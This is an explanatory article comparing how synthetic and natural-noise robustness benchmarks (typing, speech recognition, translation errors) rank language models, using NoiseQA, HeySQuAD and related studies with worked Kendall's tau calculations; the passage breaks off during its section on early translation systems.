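# Whether synthetic typo benchmarks rank language models the same way natural-error benchmarks do

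## The two kinds of benchmark and how to compare their rankings

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The text in these benchmarks is mostly clean, but much of the text that models receive comes from people who mistype, misspell, or dictate to software that mishears them. Robustness benchmarks test models on text with errors in it. Some contain synthetic noise, which means errors that a program inserts into clean text by rule, such as swapping two letters or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Others contain natural noise, which means errors made by people typing or speaking, or by real speech recognisers or translation engines processing what people said or wrote. The two kinds of benchmark may not rank models in the same order or measure the same loss of performance.

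Whether the two kinds of benchmark rank models the same way matters most to someone who has to pick a model. A hospital that wants a chatbot for patients' questions cares about the errors patients make, and random letter swaps are useful to it only if they predict how models handle those errors. Random swaps are attractive because they cost almost nothing to produce. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, published software that applies synthetic noise to any benchmark, whatever model is being tested. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, scored about 550,000 answers from five models on six existing benchmarks, using simulated typing slips and simulated speech, so they didn't need anyone to type or speak. They argue that a study with recorded speakers would cost far more and cover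 less of the problem.

Real errors are hard to collect because they are rare. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) note that building a collection means scanning large quantities of text and keeping the passages that contain errors. Such a collection may not represent the errors found elsewhere. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) point out that spelling mistakes differ between groups of people and between periods, so it is hard to know in advance which errors a deployed system will meet.

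In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) advise test designers to collect natural data whenever they can, but suggest that a reasonably built synthetic set could act as a proxy for choosing between models when they cannot. Whether it can is partly a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure, and partly a matter of comparing two ranked lists.

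### One question under each kind of error

NoiseQA includes the question "What has a Lama determined to do?", which comes from a reading test in which the model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage. The table shows the question as a model might receive it.

| Kind of error | The question | Where the error comes from |
|---|---|---|
| None | What has a Lama determined to do? | |
| Deletion | What has a Lama detemined to do? | A program removes a random letter |
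| Insertion | What has a Lama detexrmined to do? | A program adds a random letter |
| Substitution | What has a Lama detezmined to do? | A program replaces a letter with a random one |
| Swap | What has a Lama detemrined to do? | A program exchanges two adjacent letters |
| Neighbouring-key slip | Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do? | A program replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard |
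| Inserted misspelling | What has a Lama determind to do? | A program looks the word up in a list of people's misspellings |
| Elicited error | WHat has a Lama determied to do? | A person retypes the given question |
| Found error | wat did that lama decide 2 do | A user typed it for their own purposes |
| Speech-recognition error | what has a llama determined to do | A recogniser transcribes a spoken question |
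| Translation error | What is a llama determined to do? | An engine translates the question from another language |

The key slip, the retyped question, the transcript and the translation are examples from Ravichander and colleagues. The four random edits follow the definitions of Karpukhin and colleagues, who illustrate them with the word "whale" (whle, wxhale, whalz, wahle). The inserted misspelling and the found error are made-up examples.

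The last two rows contain no misspelled words. The recogniser has replaced the word for a Tibetan monk with the word for an animal and dropped the capitals and the question mark, and the translation engine has also changed the grammar, so that "has determined to" has become "is determined to". A benchmark made of letter edits contains no errors like these. Speech and translation errors can be synthetic too, if a computer voice reads the question to the recogniser or a program translates an English question into German and back. For this question, Ravichander and colleagues list the same transcript for the computer voice and for human speech. The two transcripts will not always match. Hu and colleagues built a computer-voice test but left it out of their reported runs, partly because the computer voice pronounces words so clearly that the recogniser makes hardly any mistakes.

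Found errors are harder to study than elicited ones because they come without a clean original. A tester who has both versions of a text can run the model on each and see how much the error affects the results. For a found error, such as a typo in a search query, the tester must either pay someone to write a clean version or compare the model's results across different texts, which may differ in much more than spelling. Karpukhin and colleagues ran into this problem with a collection of Reddit posts. The posts stood out for their new words and names, loose grammar, emoticons, and deliberate short forms such as "catho" for the French "catholique", but spelling errors were not especially frequent.

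### Where "natural" begins

Researchers disagree on which rows of the table are natural, mostly over the inserted misspelling. The labels "synthetic" and "natural" go back to *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017). Belinkov and Bisk wanted translated texts that contained human errors, but no such collection existed. So they compiled a look-up list of misspellings from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' writing, and replaced every word that had a misspelling in the list. They called this natural noise, and Karpukhin and colleagues kept the name.

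Ravichander and colleagues classify the same procedure as synthetic, because the errors appear outside the context in which people made them. Sperduti and Moreo call it hybrid, and add that the line between synthetic and natural errors is blurred, since a person could plausibly have typed any misspelling a program generates. Moradi and Samwald's toolkit includes common misspellings from a Wikipedia list as a simulated perturbation, alongside random insertions and deletions. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) presents a typo generator and uses a language model to judge its output. The judge rated that output natural more often than the output of a naive generator in almost every language.

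The safest way to classify a benchmark is by how its errors were produced, not by its label. An inserted misspelling looks like a human error, but a program decided where it goes and how often it occurs. Belinkov and Bisk altered up to half of the words in their texts this way, and few people misspell that many.

### How much noise, and of what sort

The error rate is the share of words that the noise alters. The error mix is the share of each kind of error, such as key slips, omissions and phonetic spellings. Two benchmarks can differ in either, and both affect the result.

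When Hu and colleagues varied the error rate, accuracy stayed roughly flat until about 12% of the words had a typing error, then fell. On school arithmetic, it dropped by 30 to 40 points once every word had one. The number of edits per word also mattered. Three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice the damage of one edit in each of 50%, presumably because a reader can still guess a word with one wrong letter. The mix of error types mattered even more. With 15.7% of all characters changed in both cases, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. These tests covered only two models and three benchmarks, and all of the noise was synthetic, so they give no direct evidence about human typing. But they show that when a synthetic test and a natural test differ in error rate and mix, it is risky to attribute the whole difference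 in results to where the errors came from.

Such small edits do harm partly because of how models split text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token. A misspelled word is usually not in the vocabulary, so it is split into several shorter tokens that rarely appear together in the training data. For example, "determied" might become "determ" and "ied". The wrong word "llama" is spelled correctly and is split no further than usual, so a speech error like this has to do harm by changing the meaning.

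Hu and colleagues found some support for this account. Across 18 kinds of alteration, the share of the question's original tokens that survived had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy, while the share of newly added tokens correlated only weakly. Most of the 18 were simulated speech or rewritten speech, though, so the result does not reflect typos alone. Typos also affect models that read letter by letter. Karpukhin and colleagues explain that these models learn to recognise short sequences of letters, which typos disrupt.

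### Scores, gaps and their order

A model's clean score is its result on the unaltered test, and its noisy score is its result on the same test with errors. The difference is the robustness gap:

robustness gap = clean score − noisy score

Sperduti and Moreo report that most papers measure robustness in this way. Expressing the gap as a share of the clean score instead can change which model looks more robust. A model that falls from 90 to 80 has lost 11% of its score, while one that falls from 40 to 32 has lost fewer points but 20% of its score.

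When two benchmarks "agree", the agreement may concern the order of the noisy scores, the order of the robustness gaps, or the size of the gaps. These can come apart completely. Take four invented models, tested clean, with synthetic noise and with natural noise:

| Model | Clean score | Noisy score, synthetic | Noisy score, natural | Gap, synthetic | Gap, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 87 | 20 | 3 |
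| B | 84 | 69 | 79 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 76 | 58 | 70 | 18 | 6 |
| D | 66 | 56 | 62 | 10 | 4 |

Both tests rank the models A, B, C, D by noisy score, so someone who only wants the model that will answer the most questions correctly can use either test and will choose A. The rankings by robustness gap differ. From smallest gap to largest, the order is D, B, C, A on the synthetic test and A, D, B, C on the natural one, so A moves from least robust to most robust. The average gap is 15.75 points on the synthetic test and 4.5 on the natural one, so the synthetic test overstates the loss by a factor of 3.5.

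The noisy scores agree here because the models differ more on the clean test than in their natural gaps. They are at least 6 points apart on the clean test, and their natural gaps differ by at most 3 points, so natural noise could not have reordered them and the clean test alone gives the right order. A synthetic benchmark is useful as a stand-in only where it predicts something that the clean scores do not, and comparing the order of the gaps is a stricter test of that.

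It is also the less reliable one, because a gap is the difference between two measurements, each with its own error. When Hu and colleagues ran the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Most of these flips cancel out in the total, but not all. Most of their benchmarks used 200 questions, so one answer is worth half a point. On a test that size, natural-error gaps of 3 and 4 points are too close to show which model is more robust.

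### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau turns the agreement between two rankings into a single number. It looks at every possible pair of models and checks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order, D pairs are in opposite orders, and there are n models with no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated.

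How well the two tests agree depends on whether the models in the table are ranked by noisy score or by gap. Four models make six pairs. All six are in the same order on both tests when ranked by noisy score, so τ = (6 − 0)/6 = 1. When the models are ranked by gap, the three pairs among B, C and D agree, because D has the smallest gap of the three and C the largest on both tests. But A has the largest gap of all four models on the synthetic test and the smallest on the natural one, so its pairs with B, C and D all disagree, and τ = (3 − 3)/6 = 0.

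Many papers report Spearman's correlation instead. It squares the distance between each model's two ranks, so one large move counts for more than several small ones. For the gaps above, it is −0.2, slightly below tau, because A moves three places. When models tie, researchers generally use tau-b, a variant of tau that corrects for ties.

With few models, tau is a coarse measure. If two neighbours in a ranking of four change places, tau drops from 1 to 0.67, whereas the same exchange among ten models leaves it at 0.96. High values also come easily by luck. If every order were equally likely, two rankings would match perfectly with probability 1 divided by the number of possible orders:

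| Models | Possible orders | Probability of perfect agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 24 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1 in 3,628,800 |

A result is conventionally considered statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Two rankings of three models can never meet that standard, and two rankings of four models meet it only if they agree perfectly. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of models in multi-turn conversation, compares its ranking of five models with those of four outside benchmarks and finds taus between 0.00 and 0.60. It rightly calls these values "descriptive rather than significant". Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 14 give a tau of 0.60 or more, so chance would produce a value that high about one time in nine.

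Ten models allow firmer conclusions, but not about middling values of tau, because chance alone spreads tau around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks that set ten models nearly the same tasks. Tau-b was 0.29 for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying who was behind an attack. Without ties, 0.29 would mean that the benchmarks ranked 29 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order and 16 in the opposite order. The disagreement coincided with different rules for extracting and scoring the models' answers. Two noise benchmarks can likewise rank models differently for reasons unrelated to the errors in the text.

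The chance figures treat every order as equally likely, which is rarely true of scores on noisy text, because a model that is much better on clean text will usually still be better on text with a few typos. A synthetic and a natural test can therefore rank four models identically far more often than 1 time in 24, even if the two kinds of noise have nothing in common. It is fairer to compare the tau between the two noisy rankings with the tau between the clean ranking and the natural one. If the clean test predicts the natural order just as well, the synthetic noise has not improved the prediction.

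## NoiseQA: typed, spoken and translated questions

NoiseQA, the source of the Lama question, is one of the few benchmarks that puts synthetic and natural errors into the same questions and tests the same models on both. Ravichander and colleagues built it to cover questions that people type, speak to a speech recogniser, or ask in another language and have translated by software. Each type has one synthetic set and one natural set, which gives three direct comparisons, each using four models and 1,190 questions.

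The questions come from XQuAD, a sample of the widely used reading test SQuAD. XQuAD was suitable because professional translators had already translated its questions into ten other languages. Errors appear only in the questions, while the Wikipedia passages containing the answers stay clean, as they would if a user were querying an edited encyclopedia.

### Building the six sets

The synthetic typing set contains one kind of error, a letter replaced by its neighbour in the same row of the keyboard. Each word has a 25% chance of containing one. For the natural set, three people retyped the questions. They could see the original, so they had no reason to misspell unfamiliar names, but they could not see what they were typing, so they could not correct it.

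For synthetic speech, a Google computer voice with an American accent read the questions aloud. For natural speech, three people recorded them. Google's speech recogniser transcribed both.

Both translation sets go through German. For the synthetic set, a program translated the English questions into German and back. The natural set uses professional German translations of the questions, which Google's engine translated back into English. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that this set is not entirely natural, because the questions were translated from English rather than thought of by German speakers.

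The sets differ a great deal in how much noise they contain. Word error rate counts the words that someone would have to replace, remove or add to recover the original, as a share of the words in the original:

| Route | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 23.9% | 7.4% |
| Speech | 16.6% | 30.7% |
| Translation | 29.4% | 43.3% |

Synthetic typing is about three times as noisy as natural typing, while synthetic speech and translation are less noisy than the natural versions. Ravichander and colleagues attribute this to how much control a tester has over the noise. They chose a high rate of typing errors, but testers can't set a commercial speech recogniser's error rate in the same way, and a computer voice is unusually easy for it to transcribe.

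Typing errors are also spread unevenly across the questions, which the averages don't show. Only 51.6% of the retyped questions in the natural set differ from the originals, so nearly half are identical to them. By contrast, the synthetic rule leaves a ten-word question unchanged about 6% of the time.

### Four models in one order

Ravichander and colleagues tested four systems, all trained on clean SQuAD questions. BiDAF, from 2017, matches words in the question against words in the passage. BiDAF-ELMo adds word representations that depend on context. BERT is a larger network that was pretrained on a large amount of raw text before it was trained on questions, and RoBERTa is a version of BERT with better-tuned pretraining. The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit according to how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

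| Model | Clean | Typing, synthetic | Typing, natural | Speech, synthetic | Speech, natural | Translation, synthetic | Translation, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.96 | 57.78 | 68.33 | 66.39 | 57.64 | 68.01 | 66.90 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.38 | 63.80 | 73.32 | 70.30 | 62.49 | 70.05 | 71.06 |
| BERT | 84.66 | 73.64 | 81.84 | 77.02 | 67.13 | 79.08 | 79.98 |
| RoBERTa | 84.42 | 76.97 | 83.37 | 81.38 | 73.61 | 80.93 | 82.13 |

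NoiseQA concludes from these scores that the ranking of the models is consistent across all types of noise, and therefore suggests that a synthetic set could stand in for a natural one. The ranking is indeed consistent. RoBERTa comes first in all six noisy columns, followed by BERT, BiDAF-ELMo and BiDAF, so Kendall's tau between any two columns is 1. The order is the same by exact match, which gives no partial credit.

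The synthetic typos may not be responsible for that agreement, because the clean scores alone give nearly the same ranking. On the 1,190 clean questions, BERT leads RoBERTa by 0.24 points. This is the only pair out of order, so the clean ranking has a tau of 0.67 with each natural ranking. The synthetic sets order this pair correctly, but so does a larger clean test. On the SQuAD development set, which has about 10,000 questions, RoBERTa leads BERT by 89.9 to 88.8, and all four models rank as they do on the natural sets.

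The synthetic sets show a gap between the top two models, BERT and RoBERTa, which score about the same on clean questions. RoBERTa leads by 3.3 points on synthetic typing and 4.4 on synthetic speech, compared with 1.5 and 6.5 on the natural versions. Its lead on speech is a strong reason to prefer it for a voice assistant, and the synthetic speech set would have revealed that lead without any recordings.

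The single order also weakens on smaller samples. Four people each recorded the same 100 questions, and BiDAF beat BiDAF-ELMo for three of them.

### Ranking the losses

Ranking models by robustness gap removes their differences on clean text. Ravichander and colleagues don't report these rankings or any tau values. The gaps below are their clean F1 scores minus their noisy ones, and the taus are calculated by counting pairs.

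| Model | Typing, synthetic | Typing, natural | Speech, synthetic | Speech, natural | Translation, synthetic | Translation, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 14.18 | 3.63 | 5.57 | 14.32 | 3.95 | 5.06 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 11.58 | 2.06 | 5.08 | 12.89 | 5.33 | 4.32 |
| BERT | 11.02 | 2.82 | 7.64 | 17.53 | 5.58 | 4.68 |
| RoBERTa | 7.45 | 1.05 | 3.04 | 10.81 | 3.49 | 2.29 |
| Average | 11.06 | 2.39 | 5.33 | 13.89 | 4.59 | 4.09 |

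| Gaps compared | Tau by F1 | Tau by exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic typing and natural typing | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Synthetic speech and natural speech | 1 | 0.67 |
| Synthetic translation and natural translation | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Synthetic typing and natural speech | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The agreement is no longer perfect for typing and translation, and for speech it is perfect under only one of the two scoring rules. Even these values somewhat overstate the agreement, because RoBERTa has the smallest gap in every column, which guarantees that three of the six model pairs agree. Among the other three models, the two translation sets agree on only one pair out of three.

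Some of the disagreements are too small to mean much. BiDAF-ELMo and BERT swap ranks between the two typing sets, but their synthetic gaps differ by only 0.56 points and their natural gaps by 0.76. With 1,190 questions, sampling error could easily produce differences that small. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same BERT model scores 74.43 on the synthetic typing set, 0.8 points higher than in the main results. Using that score would not change the order of the gaps, but the discrepancy suggests that a half-point difference is weak evidence.

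BERT's rank changes much more between synthetic typing, where it has the second-smallest gap, and natural speech, where its gap is the largest and almost 5 points larger than BiDAF-ELMo's. A developer who used a typo generator to choose a model for a voice product would have ranked BERT as more robust than both BiDAF systems, but BERT lost more than either on recorded speech.

### Punctuation and the agreement on speech

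BERT does worse on spoken questions partly because the speech recogniser leaves out punctuation. Removing only the punctuation from the clean written questions lowers BERT's score by about 5 points. RoBERTa loses only 3.0 points on the whole synthetic speech set, so it must depend less on punctuation. When Ravichander and colleagues added a question mark to the end of each natural transcript, BERT recovered 6.5 of the 17.5 points it had lost.

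This may explain why the gaps fall in the same order on both speech sets. The same recogniser transcribed the computer voice and the human voices, and it stripped the punctuation from both. If much of the difference between these models comes from their sensitivity to missing punctuation, the two sets would agree even if the computer voice were a poor imitation of a person.

Ravichander and colleagues looked at 50 questions that BERT answered correctly when they were written but incorrectly when they were transcribed from speech. Only 14% of the transcripts matched the original apart from punctuation. Another 28% were meaningless, 12% contained a name that nobody had said, and 10% had lost a name. Swaps between words that sound the same, which a tester might think of first when simulating speech errors, accounted for 4%.

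The agreement also doesn't depend much on which synthetic voice reads the questions. Ravichander and colleagues tested eight voices, one male and one female for each of four accents. With six of them, the gaps fall in the same order as on natural speech. The other two voices reverse the order of BiDAF and BiDAF-ELMo.

### How large the loss is

The synthetic sets overstate the loss from typing errors and understate the loss from speech errors. Synthetic typing errors lower BERT's score by 11.0 points and natural ones by 2.8, while synthetic speech errors lower it by 7.6 points and natural ones by 17.5. For all four models, typing is the most damaging of the three input routes on the synthetic sets but the least damaging on the natural sets, where speech is the worst by a wide margin. Getting this order wrong matters more in practice than swapping two models in the ranking, because it would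 lead a team to fix typos when its users' main problem was speech input.

Ravichander and colleagues attribute the difference in typing to the amount of noise, which probably explains most of it. Averaged over the models, F1 falls by 0.46 points for each percentage point of word error on the synthetic set and by 0.32 on the natural one. Taking the error rate into account therefore shrinks the difference in loss from 4.6-fold to 1.4-fold. This calculation assumes the loss rises in proportion to the error rate, which is doubtful. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, accuracy hardly moved until about 12% of the words had a typing error, and the retyped questions are below that level. If the older models behave similarly, lowering the synthetic error rate to 7.4% would bring the synthetic loss close to the natural one.

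The same correction doesn't work for speech. Natural speech errors lower scores more than synthetic ones per point of word error (0.45 against 0.32), so the errors in the recordings are more damaging as well as more numerous. BERT's score also varied far more between human speakers, from 33.0 to 67.3 over four people reading the same 100 questions, than between the eight computer voices, where it ranged from 70.6 to 77.4. Ravichander and colleagues did not control the recording conditions, so these ranges are weak evidence about accents, but conditions are also uncontrolled in real use.

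Of the three types of noise, translation appears to be where the synthetic and natural tests agree best, with average losses of 4.6 and 4.1 points, partly because the comparison uses German. The natural test also covers nine other languages. BERT loses 4.7 points on questions translated from German, 9.2 from Arabic and 13.6 from Thai, and a round trip through German doesn't predict the larger losses for Arabic and Thai. RoBERTa scores above BERT for all ten languages, so here too the models' ranking is more stable than the size of their losses.

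Word error rate is also a poor guide to how much translation hurts performance. The natural set has the highest rate of all six sets but one of the smaller losses, because the metric counts the changed words in a good paraphrase as errors. A Hindi speaker examined 100 translated questions that BERT got wrong after answering the English originals correctly, and judged 30% to be fair paraphrases that should have led to the same answer. Others were fluent but wrong, a kind of error that letter-editing programs don't produce. For example, a question about which market the Grainger Market had replaced became one about which market had replaced it.

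### Which errors, and in which words

Retyping produces typing errors but, by design, excludes misspellings made by people who don't know the correct spelling. To see what people type in their own questions, Ravichander and colleagues sorted the non-standard spellings in 150 Yahoo! Answers posts, 50 from each of three topics, leaving out deliberate ones such as "thanx". The last column counts the errors they attributed to typing rather than to not knowing the spelling.

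| Error | Example | Found | Attributed to typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apostrophe added or left out | it's → its | 55 | 0 |
| Space added or left out | a lot → alot | 18 | 4 |
| Letter left out | school → schol | 18 | 10 |
| Letter replaced | warranty → warrenty | 12 | 2 |
| Adjacent letters swapped | piece → peice | 11 | 9 |
| Letter added | answer → asnswer | 9 | 5 |
| Neighbouring key | of → if | 1 | 1 |

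The synthetic typing set contains only neighbouring-key slips, which account for one of the 124 errors in the sample and are the rarest kind even among the 31 attributed to typing. The sample is small and comes from an old website, and phone keyboards may well produce a different mix, but the generator's error mix is very different from the sample's. The retyped questions will differ from the sample too, since people copying a sentence in front of them are unlikely to leave out an apostrophe in the mistaken belief that it doesn't belong.

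The effect of errors also depends on which words contain them. In another test, on BERT alone, Ravichander and colleagues put synthetic errors into every function word of the questions (conjunctions, pronouns and articles) and, separately, into every content word (nouns and adjectives). The function-word errors lowered BERT's score by 6.7 points and the content-word errors by 11.7. A generator that picks words at random is as likely to alter an article as a surname, whereas people presumably make more errors in long or unfamiliar words. Two typing tests with the same error rate could therefore lower scores by quite different amounts.

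The last placement test tried to target words that people really get wrong by inserting common misspellings. Ravichander and colleagues started from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings and kept only those that a typing slip could explain. For example, they dropped misspellings that sound like the correct word, which suggest that the writer didn't know the spelling. That left 1,742 misspellings of 1,489 words. BERT scored 78.6 on 2,716 questions containing at least one of these words. They report this as a drop of 6.1 points and as a picture of what users would experience.

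The 6.1-point drop to 78.6 is hard to interpret because it is measured from BERT's clean score on XQuAD, which has only 1,190 questions. Most of the 2,716 questions in this test must come from somewhere else, probably the full SQuAD development set. BERT scores 88.8 on that set, which would make the drop about 10 points. The right comparison is BERT's clean score on the same 2,716 questions, which the paper doesn't give. Whatever the baseline, the drop would overstate everyday losses, because every question in this test contains a misspelled word, while nearly half of the retyped questions contain no error.

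### When the models have trained on the noise

A second set of results in the paper bears on the ranking claim, although Ravichander and colleagues do not use it that way. They tried to make BERT more robust and scored seven versions of it on all six sets. One was the original. Two replaced suspicious words in the question with similar words from the passage, to try to correct errors before answering. The other four were trained on questions with synthetic spelling errors, speech errors, translation errors, or all three.

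The synthetic and natural rankings by noisy score agree much less for the seven versions than they did for the four models. The table also shows how well the clean ranking agrees with the natural one. Both columns are again counted from the published F1 scores.

| Route | Tau, synthetic and natural scores | Tau, clean and natural scores |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Speech | 0.52 | −0.33 |
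| Translation | −0.05 | −0.62 |

For typing, the synthetic set does not predict the natural ranking, and the clean scores predict it better. The version trained on spelling noise comes first on the synthetic typing set, 4.4 points above the original BERT, because the test resembles its training data. On the retyped questions, its advantage is only 0.4 points. The version trained on all three kinds of noise is second on the synthetic typing set but last on the natural one, 3.3 points below the original BERT.

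For speech, the synthetic set is useful because the clean ranking is misleading. Training on speech noise lowered BERT's clean score by more than a point but raised its score on recorded speech from 67.1 to 75.9, and this version ranked near the top on the synthetic speech set. The translation figures are weak evidence because all seven versions score within 1.1 points of each other on the natural set. The paper also prints identical synthetic speech and translation scores for the version trained on speech noise, which looks like a copying error. Leaving that version out barely changes the three taus in the first column.

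Surprisingly, training on speech errors helped BERT at least as much against natural typing errors as training on spelling errors did. It raised BERT's score from 81.8 to 82.4, the largest gain from any of the four noisy training sets, while training on spelling errors raised it to 82.2. The difference is only 0.2 points, and one of the repair methods did slightly better than either, at 82.6.

The speech recogniser used for the training data may explain this. Ravichander and colleagues chose an open-source one that builds words out of fragments and gets more than half the words wrong, even when the voice is computer-generated. In one recorded question, it transcribed "selected" as "slected" and "Pro Bowl" as "probol". Such errors look more like bad typing than misheard words, and they are more varied than those a key-slip generator makes.

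### What four old models can establish

Two random rankings of four models match perfectly once in 24 times, so the agreement on speech gaps is only suggestive by itself. The four models were also easy to rank because they span two generations of technology, and the best scores 12 points more than the worst on clean text. Someone choosing a model today usually compares systems that are much closer together, more like the seven BERT versions. All four models were trained to pick their answers out of a passage, so they are not evidence about chat models that write their answers freely.

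The NoiseQA results can show that the same order of scores can occur with very different losses, and that relying on a typo generator can lead to the wrong conclusion about which input route does the most harm. One clear case is enough to show each point. Ravichander and colleagues seem to divide the work between synthetic and natural data in a similar way. Their notes to the published dataset allow developers to use the synthetic sets while building a system, but recommend a natural set for the final test where one exists.

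### Later models on paired sets

The closest thing to a repeat of the speech comparison is by Wu, Rallabandi and colleagues (2023), in *HeySQuAD*. Twelve native English speakers recorded SQuAD questions, an Amazon computer voice read the same questions, and one recogniser transcribed both. The test has 1,002 questions, with a word error rate of 19.6% for the computer voice and 27.2% for the people. These are the F1 scores of the six models that had trained only on clean text, with the gaps again obtained by subtraction:

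| Model | Clean | Computer voice | Human voices | Gap, computer voice | Gap, human voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 90.14 | 83.94 | 79.94 | 6.20 | 10.20 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.71 | 80.78 | 77.67 | 12.93 | 16.04 |
| BERT-large | 90.01 | 77.38 | 75.29 | 12.63 | 14.72 |
| BERT-base | 87.31 | 71.82 | 67.34 | 15.49 | 19.97 |
| ALBERT-base | 88.93 | 70.10 | 66.52 | 18.83 | 22.41 |
| ALBERT-large | 91.49 | 65.05 | 62.01 | 26.44 | 29.48 |

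Synthetic and human speech rank the models identically, with a tau of 1 for both the scores and the gaps. The clean scores cannot explain this agreement, because their tau with the human-voice scores is only 0.20. ALBERT-large, for example, is second on clean questions but last on spoken ones. This is better evidence for a synthetic speech test than anything in NoiseQA itself, and it comes from more models.

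It may have the same explanation, though. The recogniser writes everything in lower case without punctuation. Even where a transcript was otherwise close to the original question, the RoBERTa-large model trained on clean text scored 7 points less than one trained on transcripts. The choice of recogniser can also have a large effect. When Wu and colleagues transcribed the human recordings with Whisper, a newer recogniser, word errors fell from 27.2% to 4.7% and RoBERTa-large's score rose from 77.7 to 92.2, within 2 points of its clean score. Most of the model's drop in score had therefore come from the first recogniser. They did not test the other five models with Whisper, so their data don't show whether the ranking would stay the same.

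Training on the same kind of noise as the test also changes the ranking here. For three of the six models, the version trained on computer-generated speech scored higher than the version trained on human speech when tested on computer-generated speech, but lower when tested on human speech.

*Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation* (Ye, Ding and colleagues, 2023) includes a larger comparison on the NoiseQA questions. It compares 8 versions of a smaller XLM-R model, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and 12 versions of a larger one. The versions differ in how they were trained or in whether they kept adapting to the test questions as these arrived. Each version has one score for the synthetic sets and one for the natural sets, averaged over typing, speech and translation. Comparing the two rankings pair by pair gives a tau of 0.82 for the smaller model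 and 0.91 for the larger.

Those are high values for so many versions, and general ability doesn't fully account for them. The paper gives no clean English score for most versions, but it gives their scores on XQuAD in eleven languages, without added noise. The tau between these scores and the natural-noise scores is 0.68 for the smaller model and 0.53 for the larger, so the synthetic noise improves the prediction.

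There are two reasons for caution. The versions that adjust themselves during the test have adapted to synthetic errors on one set and to natural errors on the other, so they are not strictly the same model both times. The averaging over routes also conceals a good deal. With the updating method that Ye and colleagues propose, the smaller XLM-R averages 79.9 on the synthetic sets and 79.4 on the natural ones, which looks like near-perfect agreement about the size of the loss. Broken down by route, it isn't:

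| Route | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 77.3 | 82.9 |
| Speech | 82.0 | 74.7 |
| Translation | 80.3 | 80.6 |

The synthetic sets are too hard on typing and too easy on speech, just as they were in 2021, and the two errors cancel out. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), which tests models that detect events in Bangla text, risks the same problem because it averages scores on real recogniser errors and simulated spelling errors into a single measure of robustness.

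Other later work uses only natural or only synthetic errors. The revised version of *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets* (2020) tests several BERT models on the three natural NoiseQA sets but not the synthetic ones. Work on instruction-following models tends to use synthetic errors instead. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) adds generated speech and typing errors to a multiple-choice exam, using a language model to imitate the speech errors. The nearest recent test with human recordings, *SCENEBench* (2026), covers models that take audio input directly. It finds that their scores change a lot between synthetic and human clips, up on some tasks and down on others, but that the models' relative performance stays broadly the same for background sounds.

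Hu and colleagues have no human-typed or human-spoken set to check their ranking against, but their results do bear on whether speech or typing does more harm. On arithmetic and programming tasks, simulated speech lowered scores by 6 to 7 points more than simulated typing overall, and it lowered them more for all five models on each of the four benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions there was no difference. Speech also did more harm than typing in NoiseQA's natural sets, but less in its synthetic ones. The match with the natural sets may be a coincidence, because Hu and colleagues' simulated speech is mostly a language model's rewording of the question in a spoken style, with few misheard words.

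## Early translation systems tested on random edits and human misspellings

NoiseQA's four models ranked in the same order whatever the type of error. Machine translation results from four years earlier were less consistent. Belinkov and Bisk tested three translation systems on synthetic noise and on inserted human misspellings. The two tests rank the systems identically for German and in exactly opposite orders for Czech. They mainly wanted to show that noise of any kind breaks translation and don't report rank correlations, so the taus below come from counting pairs in their published scores.

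### Systems, edits and misspelling lists

All three systems translate into English and use the letters inside words in different ways. *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation* (Lee, Cho and Hofmann, 2016) introduced char2char, which processes a sentence as one string of characters. It detects patterns of one to eight letters, then condenses every five characters into one unit. Nematus splits words into tokens, much as current language models do. charCNN keeps words as units but builds its representation of each word from the six-letter patterns within it.

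Belinkov and Bisk downloaded char2char and Nematus models already trained on data from an annual translation competition. They trained charCNN themselves on transcripts of TED talks. The test sentences also come from TED talks, which gave charCNN an advantage.

Their four synthetic noises are harsh:

| Noise | What the program does | "noise" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchanges two adjacent letters, never the first or last, in every word of four or more letters | nosie |
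| Middle scramble | Shuffles all letters except the first and last | nisoe |
| Full scramble | Shuffles all the letters | iones |
| Key slip | Replaces one letter in every word with a neighbour on the keyboard | noide |

The misspelling lists differ in source and size. Where a word had several misspellings, the program chose one at random.

| Language | Source of the misspellings | Words on the list | Test words altered | Test sentences |
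|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Wikipedia edits | 65,156 | 41% | about 800 |
| German | Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing | 1,344 | 40% | about 1,400 |
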